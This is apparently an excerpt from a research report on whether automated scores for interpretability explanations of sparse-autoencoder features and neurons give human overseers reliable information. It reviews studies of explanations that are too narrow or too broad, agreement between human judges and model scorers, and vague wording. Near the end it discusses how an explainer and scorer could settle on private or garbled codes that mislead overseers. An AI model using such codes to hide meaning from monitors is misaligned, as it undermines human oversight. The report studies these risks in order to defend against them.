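The "belt" explanation could easily pass an ordinary test, because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt" and most other texts don't. The error only appears when a model writes new sentences about belts and the feature doesn't fire.

Puri and colleagues also tested whether choosing explanations by simulation score would avoid these problems. They took a sample of Llama 3.1 8B neurons with published explanations and compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. The top tenth did only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This may be partly because the explainer's developers had trained it on explanations with high simulation scores, which would favour whatever raises the score. Selecting for high simulation scores, in training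 or afterwards, didn't remove explanations that were too narrow.

### Features that fire on only some of what they seem to be about

Newer methods test an explanation on fresh texts and revise it based on the results, which has exposed some errors. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature of the model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia explained as negative contractions with "n't". The feature didn't activate on "won't" or "don't", but did respond to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been explained as web development instructions. It didn't activate on any texts written from that explanation, because it was about the programming language Dart. Both examples come from researchers demonstrating a better method, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

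In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimate a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples for each feature, but no explanation of it, and had the model write ten similar texts. The features came from a million-feature sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model Gemma 2 2B.

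Of the 1,347 features with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The other 94% or so fired on more than half, which is good evidence for the second premise. But these were the easier features, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their original 10,000, excluding those that were rare or that often didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

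Poor test texts can't explain the failures. In a blinded check of 62 new texts on which a feature hadn't fired, annotators rated 79% indistinguishable from the activating examples. Real activating examples got the same rating 83% of the time. For these features, any explanation a person would naturally give after reading the examples will be too broad. Tian and colleagues point to one known cause, feature absorption. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, which have more of these specialised features.

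An overseer who relies on a "harmful requests" feature needs it to fire on all kinds of harmful requests, and a high detection score makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it. Features for abstract behaviour may be less dependable than the 94% suggests. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In each of 22 set-ups, the researchers picked the 100 features with the biggest difference and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the set-up.

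They then had a language model write counterexamples for some of the remaining features. It could make the features fire on text that only had the style of reasoning, such as a rambling complaint about a coffee machine, and stop them firing by rewording real reasoning without changing its meaning. None of the features passed every test. An overseer who took one of them to mean "the model is reasoning" would get both false alarms and misses. The researchers had chosen these features by comparing activations, not for high explanation scores, and their criteria were strict, so the result is better evidence about the label "reasoning" than about scored explanations in general.

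### The features that carry most of the activation

Researchers often report the average score over a sample of features, each counting equally. But features don't contribute equally to what an SAE represents. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, which is its share of all activation on a token:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* on input *x*. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some SAEs.

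Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, ten of which carry 7.8% of the activation. If those ten have worthless explanations that score 0 and all the others score 0.8, the average over all features is 0.7995. That is almost the same as if every explanation scored 0.8, even though 7.8% of the activation an overseer sees would come with a worthless explanation. A random sample of a few hundred features would probably not include any of the ten.

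Zhang and Wang therefore divided the features of each SAE into four groups by average dominance and tested each group separately. The scorer got an explanation and three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Averaged over the SAEs, the scorer was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. It did worse on the most dominant quarter than on the rest in 65.2% of SAEs.

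The difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.000001), and it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often. But it is small, and giving dominant features their full weight would lower the average by a couple of points at most. The difference was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. Zhang and Wang suggest that this may be because their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had many features active at once. Average scores therefore overstate the quality of explanations for the features an overseer will see most, but by much less than top-and-random sampling overstates the quality of explanations in general.

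### Broader samples and harder negatives

Defenders of scoring can reply that most of these problems come from how researchers choose the texts, and that researchers can choose better ones. Paulo and colleagues, for example, show the explainer examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The resulting explanations did better on average than those based only on top examples when tested on 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones.

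However, the explanations based on the whole range were less specific. Those based on top examples were better for ruling out inactive texts, and Paulo and colleagues found that some of the whole-range explanations were too broad to be meaningful. This trade may be bad for an overseer who uses a feature as an alarm, because it replaces false alarms with misplaced confidence when the alarm doesn't go off.

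Harder negatives, meaning inactive texts that resemble the active ones, have the opposite effect. For the "2000" neuron, a search for similar texts would probably find some containing "2001", while five random texts would almost never include one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) selects its negatives this way, using a separate model to measure how similar two texts are. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that such negatives expose overly broad explanations more effectively. In its method, the explainer also revises its explanation step by step and lists a feature's separate components, so that the explanation can cover more than one concept without becoming vague.

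*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines the two remedies by showing the explainer up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. A score on harder negatives is harder to interpret, because it measures how well the explanation separates a feature from its closest neighbours, not how often the explanation will be wrong on ordinary text.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests using texts generated from an explanation favour explanations that are too narrow, because those texts can't reveal what the explanation leaves out. Huang and colleagues avoided this bias by also searching a corpus for activating phrases.

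Better sampling within one corpus can't show whether a pattern holds outside it, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora. An overseer of a customer service model would want one of them to consist of real customer conversations, including some with false answers.

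## How far human judges and model scorers agree

The third premise is that a person and the scorer get the same information from an explanation. A direct test is to give both the same explanation and texts, have both predict where the feature fires, and compare their predictions one by one. Researchers have compared people with models many times since 2023, but rarely in exactly this way.

"Human evaluation" can mean at least three different tasks. In a preference task, people look at several explanations of a feature and choose the best. In a prediction task, they read one explanation and say which new texts or images will activate the feature. In a pattern task, they see only examples and have to work out what the ones that activate the feature have in common. The prediction task is the only one in which people do what the scorer does. In a preference task, people can choose an explanation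 because it sounds sensible, and in a pattern task, they can see a pattern that the explanation describes badly.

### Preferences and human-written explanations

In their study of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write their own explanations and judge existing ones. The contractors tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, which mildly supports the premise that explanations a model can simulate are meaningful to people. But preferring one explanation to another doesn't show what a person would predict from either.

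Bills and colleagues also reported, from the contractors' work, that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. Atkinson and Feucht add that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance in the human evaluation. A person could therefore have learned more from some explanations than the simulator did, so a low score in that data set may understate how useful an explanation is. The third premise can fail in this way too, although scores that overstate usefulness are more dangerous for an overseer.

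Newer models have narrowed the gap with humans in writing explanations. EleutherAI found that language models' explanations of SAE features were similar to people's, though one team member wrote all the human explanations, for 35 features.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) treat human judgment as the gold standard and accept a model as a valid judge only if its verdicts correlate strongly with people's. They also doubt that explanations are the right thing to test. Paulo and Belrose would call a feature interpretable if a person could tell which texts activate it, even if that person couldn't describe the pattern in a sentence.

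They therefore used a pattern task. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four of them activate the feature about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. Highlights mark the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder, so that a lack of highlights doesn't give it away. A judge who guesses at random finds the intruder 20% of the time. The features came from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

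Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges themselves, working through 56 features, most with 10 to 20 sets of passages each. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its accuracy on each feature correlated at 0.84 with human accuracy. Two people who each judged 40 features correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude correlated at 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other. These last three figures are rough because the two people saw only three to five sets per feature. By this measure, a good model agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other.

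When the scores differed, the people usually did better than the model. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news, because it suggests that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. An overseer can probably make sense of a feature if a model can.

Agreement with people depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The four larger models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. They may share biases that people don't have, but noise in the human scores could also explain the difference, because noise tends to lower correlations. If the true accuracy is 65%, a human score based on 15 sets per feature has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a model score based on 100 sets.

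There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.84. The human judges had designed the task and knew what SAE features tend to look like, so an overseer without that background might do worse. The random highlights may also make the intruder easy to spot. If the highlights in four passages fall on the names of rivers and those in the fifth fall on "of" and "then", a judge can pick the fifth without understanding the feature. People and models could both use that clue, which would raise their agreement. It can't have worked every time, since people and models both failed on some features.

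Human accuracy agreed less closely with the scores that depend on explanations, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. With 56 features, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.27 to 0.67 for detection.

Most of this drop comes from the change of task rather than from people and scorers interpreting explanations differently. Fuzzing and detection depend on how well the explainer described the feature, while the intruder task depends only on the feature. A clear feature with a poor explanation should therefore do well on the intruder task and badly on the other two. The same drop appears when a model looks for the intruder. Its accuracy correlated 0.74 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection. Paulo and Belrose give good evidence that people and models see the same patterns in examples, but neither had explanations to read in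 the intruder task, so the third premise remains untested.

### Predictions by three annotators

Two studies from 2026 had people make predictions. *SAEExplainer* recruited three annotators, each of whom judged 50 features. For each feature, the annotator read an explanation without knowing which method had produced it, then chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and one that was similar in meaning but didn't activate it.

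| Source of the explanation | Correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 |

Activation Oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Guessing would give 25 out of 50. An annotator who knew the answer for 12 features and guessed on the other 38 would average 31, so Neuronpedia's default explanations were little help in telling a feature's real triggers from near misses. To reach 43.67, the annotator would have to know about 37 answers. The same people did much better with better explanations, which suggests that the main obstacle was the wording rather than the readers.

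The annotators' ranking agrees well with one of the team's automated measures, generative accuracy. A model writes ten sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share that activate the feature at more than half of its recorded maximum. The team computed this for six combinations of model and layer, and the order of the five methods was the same in five. In the sixth, Neuronpedia's default explanations beat GPT-5's. The annotators' order differs from the usual automated one only at the bottom, where Neuronpedia's default and Activation Oracles swap places, with a gap of 0.67 features between them.

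Another automated measure, the input score, agrees less well with the annotators' results. It checks whether five texts that fit the explanation activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated ones. GPT-5's explanations scored higher than Claude's in four of the six combinations, but the annotators did better with Claude's. The difference in the annotators' results was three features in 50, which could easily be chance. The team also didn't have a model choose between the same pairs of texts, so the study can't show whether people and models would have made the same mistakes.

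In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared human and GPT-5-mini answers on the same texts to check whether the model could reliably judge the results of their new method for training SAEs. Three annotators from their university, with high-school-level English, worked on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they read passages with the active words highlighted, summarised the pattern in one sentence, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The resulting scores for each feature had an average correlation of 0.74 with the model's.

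The annotators matched the model on nearly every prediction, but their correlations with it were lower and varied more. Each annotator made 450 predictions, so the match rates of 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% correspond to 10, 15 and 11 differences from the model. The correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, so the annotator with 11 differences had a much higher correlation than the one with 10. Each feature has 15 passages, so one changed answer moves its score by almost 0.07. If most features score above 0.9, as the averages suggest, a few changed answers are enough to change their order.

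Many of the 15 passages also seem to have been easy. Jin and colleagues print a sample test for a feature explained as words for round or circular shapes. Five of its passages describe something round or circular, nine contain nothing of the kind, and one mentions the eleventh round of a racing championship. Any two careful readers will agree on the other fourteen, so only the racing passage can reveal a difference in how they understand the explanation. A match rate of 97.3% may therefore hide frequent disagreement on the few passages that need interpretation.

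GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time on SAEs of the kinds the annotators worked with. If that also holds for these 30 features, the model was wrong on about 8% of the passages. The annotators differed from it on fewer than 3%, so they would have made the same mistake as the model on at least 5%. The annotators and the model would then have matched each other more often than either matched the feature.

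This is encouraging for the third premise, because people and the model seem to make similar predictions. But their agreement doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since both could wrongly predict that a feature will fire on "eleventh round". The study also isn't an ideal test, because the annotators made predictions from their own explanations, while the model used one written by another model. The study therefore can't separate differences in how people and models write explanations from differences in how they read them.

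### A crowd in the simulator's place

The largest comparison, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods each produced an explanation for every neuron, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the resulting 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation.

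A worker sees an explanation such as "ground beetle" and 15 images, and ticks the images that show it, without needing to know anything about the neuron. The explanation's score is the correlation between the workers' labels and the neuron's activations, so the workers do what a simulator would do. In the automated version, SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, provides the labels. People and machine therefore work from the same explanation, which makes this the most direct of these tests of the third premise. However, SigLIP is not a language model, and the explanations mostly name things that a picture either shows or doesn't.

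Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often crowd workers make mistakes by having nine workers label each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". About 13% of the answers contradicted the labels in the data set. At that error rate, false positives would far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. The test set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so a worker who checked all of them for one class would mark about 44 images correctly and 6,500 wrongly. Having three workers label every image would also cost about $600 per explanation.

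Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling to match the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. They favoured images for which the product of the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate is large, since these affect the correlation most. They then weighted each image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and *q* its actual chance, so that the favoured images don't distort the result.

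To deal with the errors, they combined the votes using Bayes' rule. Suppose *k* of *m* workers tick an image, each worker has an error rate η, and β is the probability, before any votes, that the image contains the concept. The probability after the votes is

$$P = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

One version of the analysis sets β to 1% for every image, so SigLIP doesn't affect the labels. The other sets β to SigLIP's estimate for each image. The choice matters a lot because the 2025 study had only two workers per image. If both tick an image, the first version gives a probability of 31%. The second gives 98% if SigLIP's estimate was 50%, and 4% if it was 0.1%. Because the second version's results depend partly on SigLIP's estimates, they can't serve as independent evidence that people agree with SigLIP.

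The table shows the average scores from SigLIP alone and from the version without SigLIP's estimates. The 2026 columns come from *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which reports a larger round of the study, with three workers per image and 180 images per pair, up from 90.

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP | ResNet-50: people, 2025 | ResNet-50: people, 2026 | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: people, 2025 | ViT: people, 2026 |
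|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.056 |

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the order of the methods had remained stable and that this showed SigLIP's scores were reliable. Linear Explanations, which chooses a concept to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, does come first in every column. On ViT, the entire 2025 order matches SigLIP's.

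On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect, which has language models describe a neuron's top images, rises from fourth place to second when only people's ratings are used. It falls to third when SigLIP's estimates are included. In the 2026 data, it is third on ResNet-50, less than 0.001 behind CLIP-Dissect. On ViT, the bottom three methods are now in the reverse of SigLIP's order, and including SigLIP's estimates restores that order.

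Most of these reversals are too small to mean much. In 2025, Describe-and-Dissect led CLIP-Dissect by 0.008 on ResNet-50, but each average had a standard error of 0.013. The ratings don't establish either that the order remained stable or that human and SigLIP rankings differ. They can separate good methods from bad ones but can't reliably rank the methods in between.

Even Linear Explanations' first place is less secure than it looks, because the method used SigLIP to choose its concepts and so may have an advantage when SigLIP is also the judge. In the 2026 data for ViT, adding SigLIP's estimates raises its score from 0.102 to 0.245, while Describe-and-Dissect only goes from 0.069 to 0.090. Linear Explanations clearly beats CLIP-Dissect on both models when those estimates are included (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but its lead could be chance when only people's ratings are used (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50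 and 0.43 on ViT).

In a test on neurons with clear concepts, *Beyond Top Activations* found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation. The 2026 study collected 540, so where the crowd and SigLIP disagree slightly, the crowd may well be wrong. The comparison could come out differently for concepts that are harder to recognise than a lizard, or with different raters. Crowd workers aren't experts and may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, but someone overseeing a medical or legal system might need the specialist descriptions.

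### From average agreement to a single explanation

A ranking of explanation methods is based on averages over many features, so errors on individual features mostly cancel out. Human judges and a model scorer can therefore agree perfectly on the ranking even if they often disagree about individual features. Suppose the model scores method A's explanation above method B's for 70 features out of 100, and people also prefer A's for 70. A is better by both measures, but the 70 features need not be the same ones, and in the worst case people and the model disagree on 60 of the 100.

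Current papers mostly use human checks to support averages. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for instance, has GPT-4o rate 100 random features for each type of SAE, reports the mean, and validates GPT-4o's ratings against human annotators. This is a sensible check for comparing SAEs, but an overseer can't tell from it whether one feature's score reflects how they will understand its explanation.

Correlations across features are more informative about this than rankings of methods. If two scores roughly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that they put two randomly chosen features in the same order is

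$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Claude and the human judges in the intruder task, where *r* was 0.84, would put two features in the same order 82% of the time. The figure is 74% for fuzzing and the human judges and 67% for detection, compared with 50% by chance. So if one feature has a higher detection score than another, the odds are only about two to one that a person will also find its pattern clearer. Detection scores are therefore useful for sorting thousands of features, but they are weak evidence for deciding whether to trust a single one.

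Validating one score against human judgments also doesn't validate another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the simulation score to image models and validated it in a user survey. The adapted score didn't correlate with established measures of SAE interpretability, and those measures didn't correlate with each other. One of them, the monosemanticity score, is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are, and other researchers had also validated it with people. Two uncorrelated scores can't both correlate above 0.71 with the same human judgments, so the simulation and monosemanticity scores can't both be close substitutes for them, even if each passed its own check.

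People who look at features one at a time do sometimes disagree with how a model scores an explanation. Neuronpedia has let visitors write their own explanations and see how they score against GPT's. One visitor complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Another considered their own explanation more specific than the top-scoring one, which they called "accurate by overgeneralizing". A third thought that an explanation about recaps of soccer games deserved a higher score. These are anecdotes from people whose explanations had just scored lower than a model's, and some of them may have been wrong about the feature. But the second complaint fits the known bias of these scores towards explanations that are too broad, and averages over thousands of features would not reveal any of these disagreements.

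An overseer who depends on one explanation can check it by using it to predict where the feature will fire, then comparing those predictions with the scorer's and with the real activations. Random passages are a poor test because nearly everyone predicts them correctly. For the feature explained as "statements the speaker knows to be false", better tests are fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes, where two readers of the explanation could make different predictions.

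## How a person and a model can read the same words differently

The third premise is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. An explanation is *readable* if a person finds it clear. It is *decodable* if some model can use it to predict where the feature fires, which a good score shows. A person and a model *understand it alike* if they make the same predictions from it. None of these properties guarantees either of the others. An overseer who sees a clear sentence with a high score knows that it is readable and decodable, but may assume without checking that the scorer understood it the same way.

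If a mix-up pairs the explanation "days of the week" with a feature for legal terms, people and models will make the same wrong predictions from it. The explanation is readable and both understand it the same way, but it isn't decodable.

Models can also understand text that people can't read. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to turn ordinary sentences into strings that look like noise. A sentence about a company's share price became a jumble of broken words, brackets and code. Five models not used in the search correctly answered an average of 80% of questions about such strings, compared with 98% for the original sentences.

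Melamed, McCabe and colleagues had earlier done something similar with instructions in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). Their garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". This isn't readable, but it still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", so many people would guess the meaning correctly and understand it as the model does.

The worst case for an overseer is text that a person can read and a model can decode, but that means different things to each, because nothing about it looks wrong. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found an example by accident in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, an invented word for single-sentence answers, then asked the model for synonyms. One was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average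 length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They rely on their own judgment that people wouldn't read "lack" this way. A generous reader might take "lack" to mean "short", but most people would probably ask what was lacking.

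### Vague wording

Huang and colleagues test an explanation by treating it as a description of the set of strings on which the neuron should fire. For many of OpenAI's explanations, the wording doesn't make clear which strings belong to the set. One example Huang and colleagues give is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".

One reader might take this to mean that the neuron fires on any year and the examples happened to come mostly from those decades. Another might take it to mean that the neuron fires only on those decades, with a few exceptions. If both readers judge the years 1984, 1987, 2003, 2008, 1935, 1968, 1994 and 2015, the first predicts that the neuron fires on all eight, and the second predicts that it fires on only the first four. If the neuron fires only on the two decades, the second reader gets all eight right and the first gets half of them wrong, though both have read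 the sentence correctly. If the test instead uses random passages without any years as its inactive examples, both readers get a perfect score and nobody notices the ambiguity.

More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the vague phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Other explanations name a broad category and then a narrower one. A reader given "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" can't tell whether to expect activity on a question mark.

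These ambiguities do mislead people. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 24 AI experts read explanations of features and write phrases that should activate them. One explanation was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", but the feature doesn't activate without it.

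People and models often agree on what vague words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and mostly gave similar numbers. The widest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People themselves disagree about that word, with some putting it near 0 and others near 50, which is close to the models' number.

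When the models also had to give a reason, each model's numbers varied less between attempts, but the models differed more from each other. A scorer that reasons before it answers may therefore become more consistent without getting closer to how others read the explanation.

A model may miss finer distinctions between words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, then replaced "slightly" with nine other words. The model typically set the share of time to 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and to 45% for "moderately". If a scorer treats words this way, an explainer's choice between "somewhat" and "slightly" has no effect on the score. Tabach tested one model on one task and has no human answers for comparison, so people might also treat some of these words as equivalent.

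### A misconception that two models share

Suppose an explainer and a scorer both use "sarcasm" to mean any exaggerated praise. The explainer gives that label to a feature that fires on exaggerated praise, sincere or not, and the scorer correctly predicts that the feature will fire on a sincere, gushing thank-you letter. The shared error raises the score, and an overseer who reads the label takes the letter for a sarcastic one. If only one of the models made the error, the score would drop and somebody might investigate.

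Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, warn that an explainer and a scorer can share misconceptions, and they recommend using different models for the two roles. Their own two models were different versions of the image-and-text model SigLIP, so the two may well have shared some. Oikarinen and Weng also adjusted the scorer to match human labels, using two numbers that control how readily it marks a concept as present. This can correct a scorer that marks concepts as present too often, but it can't change which images the scorer ranks highest for a word, so a misunderstanding of the word would remain.

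Some misunderstandings come from the way models process text. Huang and colleagues found that most of GPT-3.5's mistakes in writing their test sentences involved properties like spelling, because the model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. A person checking an explanation about words that start with "an" can look at the letters, but two models could make the same spelling mistake and confirm each other's answer.

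Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide some evidence in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that models read instructions in similar ways. They gave identical rating criteria to three language models and to Jev, the model Chen used as a scorer. On all seven sets of texts rated on graded scales, the models agreed more with each other than with human ratings. Where Jev made its most confident errors on these sets, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time; they would have done so about 50% of the time if their errors had been independent.

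This doesn't show that the models misunderstood the criteria. The human raters followed each data set's own instructions, which may have included rules the models weren't given. On four of the six sets that allow the comparison, the models also agreed with the ratings more closely than individual raters agreed with the average of the others. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the models' criteria to untrained people, which would show whether the difference lies in the text or in the readers.

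### A nonsense string that scores 0.97

An explanation could read "velvet seven harbour inwards" and score 0.97. It would pass the shuffled control, because replacing it with another feature's string would make the predictions worse. The score depends on the words, but only the scorer can use them. An overseer would at least notice that the words make no sense. A private code in plain English would be worse. If the models used "polite requests" to mean veiled threats, the overseer would see a clear explanation with a high score and misunderstand it.

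The best argument against worrying about this is that it is unclear how such a code would arise. Both models learned their vocabulary from human text, where "polite requests" means polite requests. They would also have to share the same private meaning, but researchers don't usually train the explainer and the scorer together, and the explainer writes its sentence without feedback on how well the scorer can use it.

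The argument is convincing for most explanations, but it is weaker when the same model writes the explanations and makes predictions from them, as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's original loop. Any odd association that affects the explanations will then also affect the predictions. The example of "lack" shows that such associations exist and that two models from the same company can share them. But Hewitt and colleagues found this one only after training a new word into Gemma and asking about it.

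Some newer methods train the explainer and the scorer together, so the premise that the explainer gets no feedback from the scorer doesn't hold for them. If this training rewards the two models for accurate predictions, it rewards any wording that the scorer can decode, whatever that wording means to people. The models start from human language, but that reward doesn't require them to keep using words the way people do.

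The feedback doesn't have to change the models. Duan et al. and Melamed et al. adjusted only the text. For 92 of 100 instructions, the garbled text that Melamed et al. found reproduced the effect of the original more closely than GPT-4's plain English reconstruction did. Picking the best-scoring of several explanations applies the same pressure, but much more weakly, because all the candidates are in ordinary English.

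### Words the overseer doesn't know

An explanation can also be precise and correct but use terms that the overseer doesn't understand. One feature's explanation earlier in this report mentioned positions in American football, particularly the tight end. A model can easily apply this explanation, but someone who has never watched the sport won't know whether "linebacker" counts.

Familiar words with a technical meaning are more dangerous than unknown words, which at least prompt the overseer to look them up. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. An overseer without legal training who reads "consideration in agreements" may expect the feature to fire on thoughtful behaviour. A lawyer would make the same predictions as the scorer, so a check with expert readers would not reveal the misreading.

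### Which tests reveal the difference

| Problem | Paraphrase | Scorer from another family | Human predictions | Examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Only if each paraphrase settles on one meaning | Sometimes | Yes, with several people | Yes |
| Shared misconception | Unlikely | Only if the new scorer doesn't share it | Yes | Yes, if a person checks them |
| Private code | Yes, if the paraphraser doesn't know the code | Unreliable | Yes | Yes, if a person checks them |
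| Specialist terms | No, but plainer wording may solve the problem | No | Yes, if the people resemble the overseer | Yes |

Paraphrasing an explanation changes its words but keeps its ordinary meaning, so any private code in the wording should stop working. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, simulation and detection scores stayed mostly the same after paraphrasing, which is evidence that ordinary explanations don't contain such codes.

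Using a scorer from another company is easy but proves less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

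$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With an average error correlation of 0.56, these three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Some of their shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would affect the correlation a lot because the judges are wrong only 8% of the time. The errors of leading models and small open ones had an average correlation of only 0.07, so a small open model is a more independent second scorer, though it makes more mistakes. Duan and colleagues' garbled texts also worked across model families, so a second scorer from another family might not expose a code.

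The most direct test is to have people read the explanations. *DECODE* has users look for a pattern in a feature's examples before they see explanations from three explainers of different families, so that the explanations don't influence what they notice. It treats agreement among the explainers as a sign of reliability but acknowledges that the agreement may reflect shared biases.

Asking for examples and counterexamples takes less work. An overseer could ask the explainer whether the "years" neuron should fire on 1968, or ask for three examples of "sarcasm". If one of the three were a sincere thank-you letter, the overseer would see the misconception immediately. The examples only show how the explainer uses its words, so someone still has to run them through the subject model to see whether the feature fires.

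### Writing explanations in a formal language

Huang and colleagues doubt that natural language is the right medium for explanations. When people find a statement ambiguous, they can ask what the speaker meant, but the methods of 2023 did not allow this. Explainers could write in a restricted, less ambiguous form of English, but people would need training to read it. Huang and colleagues argue that if people need training anyway, it may be better to use an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language.

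Boggust and colleagues built something in between, called semantic regexes. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. The explanation of the "p.m." feature becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, and every participant who saw this version included "p.m." in their phrases.

Semantic regexes scored about as well as ordinary explanations on automated tests, and they were more consistent. When the explainer described the same feature from different sets of examples, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time. Two methods that use ordinary English produced identical explanations 12.2% and 0% of the time.

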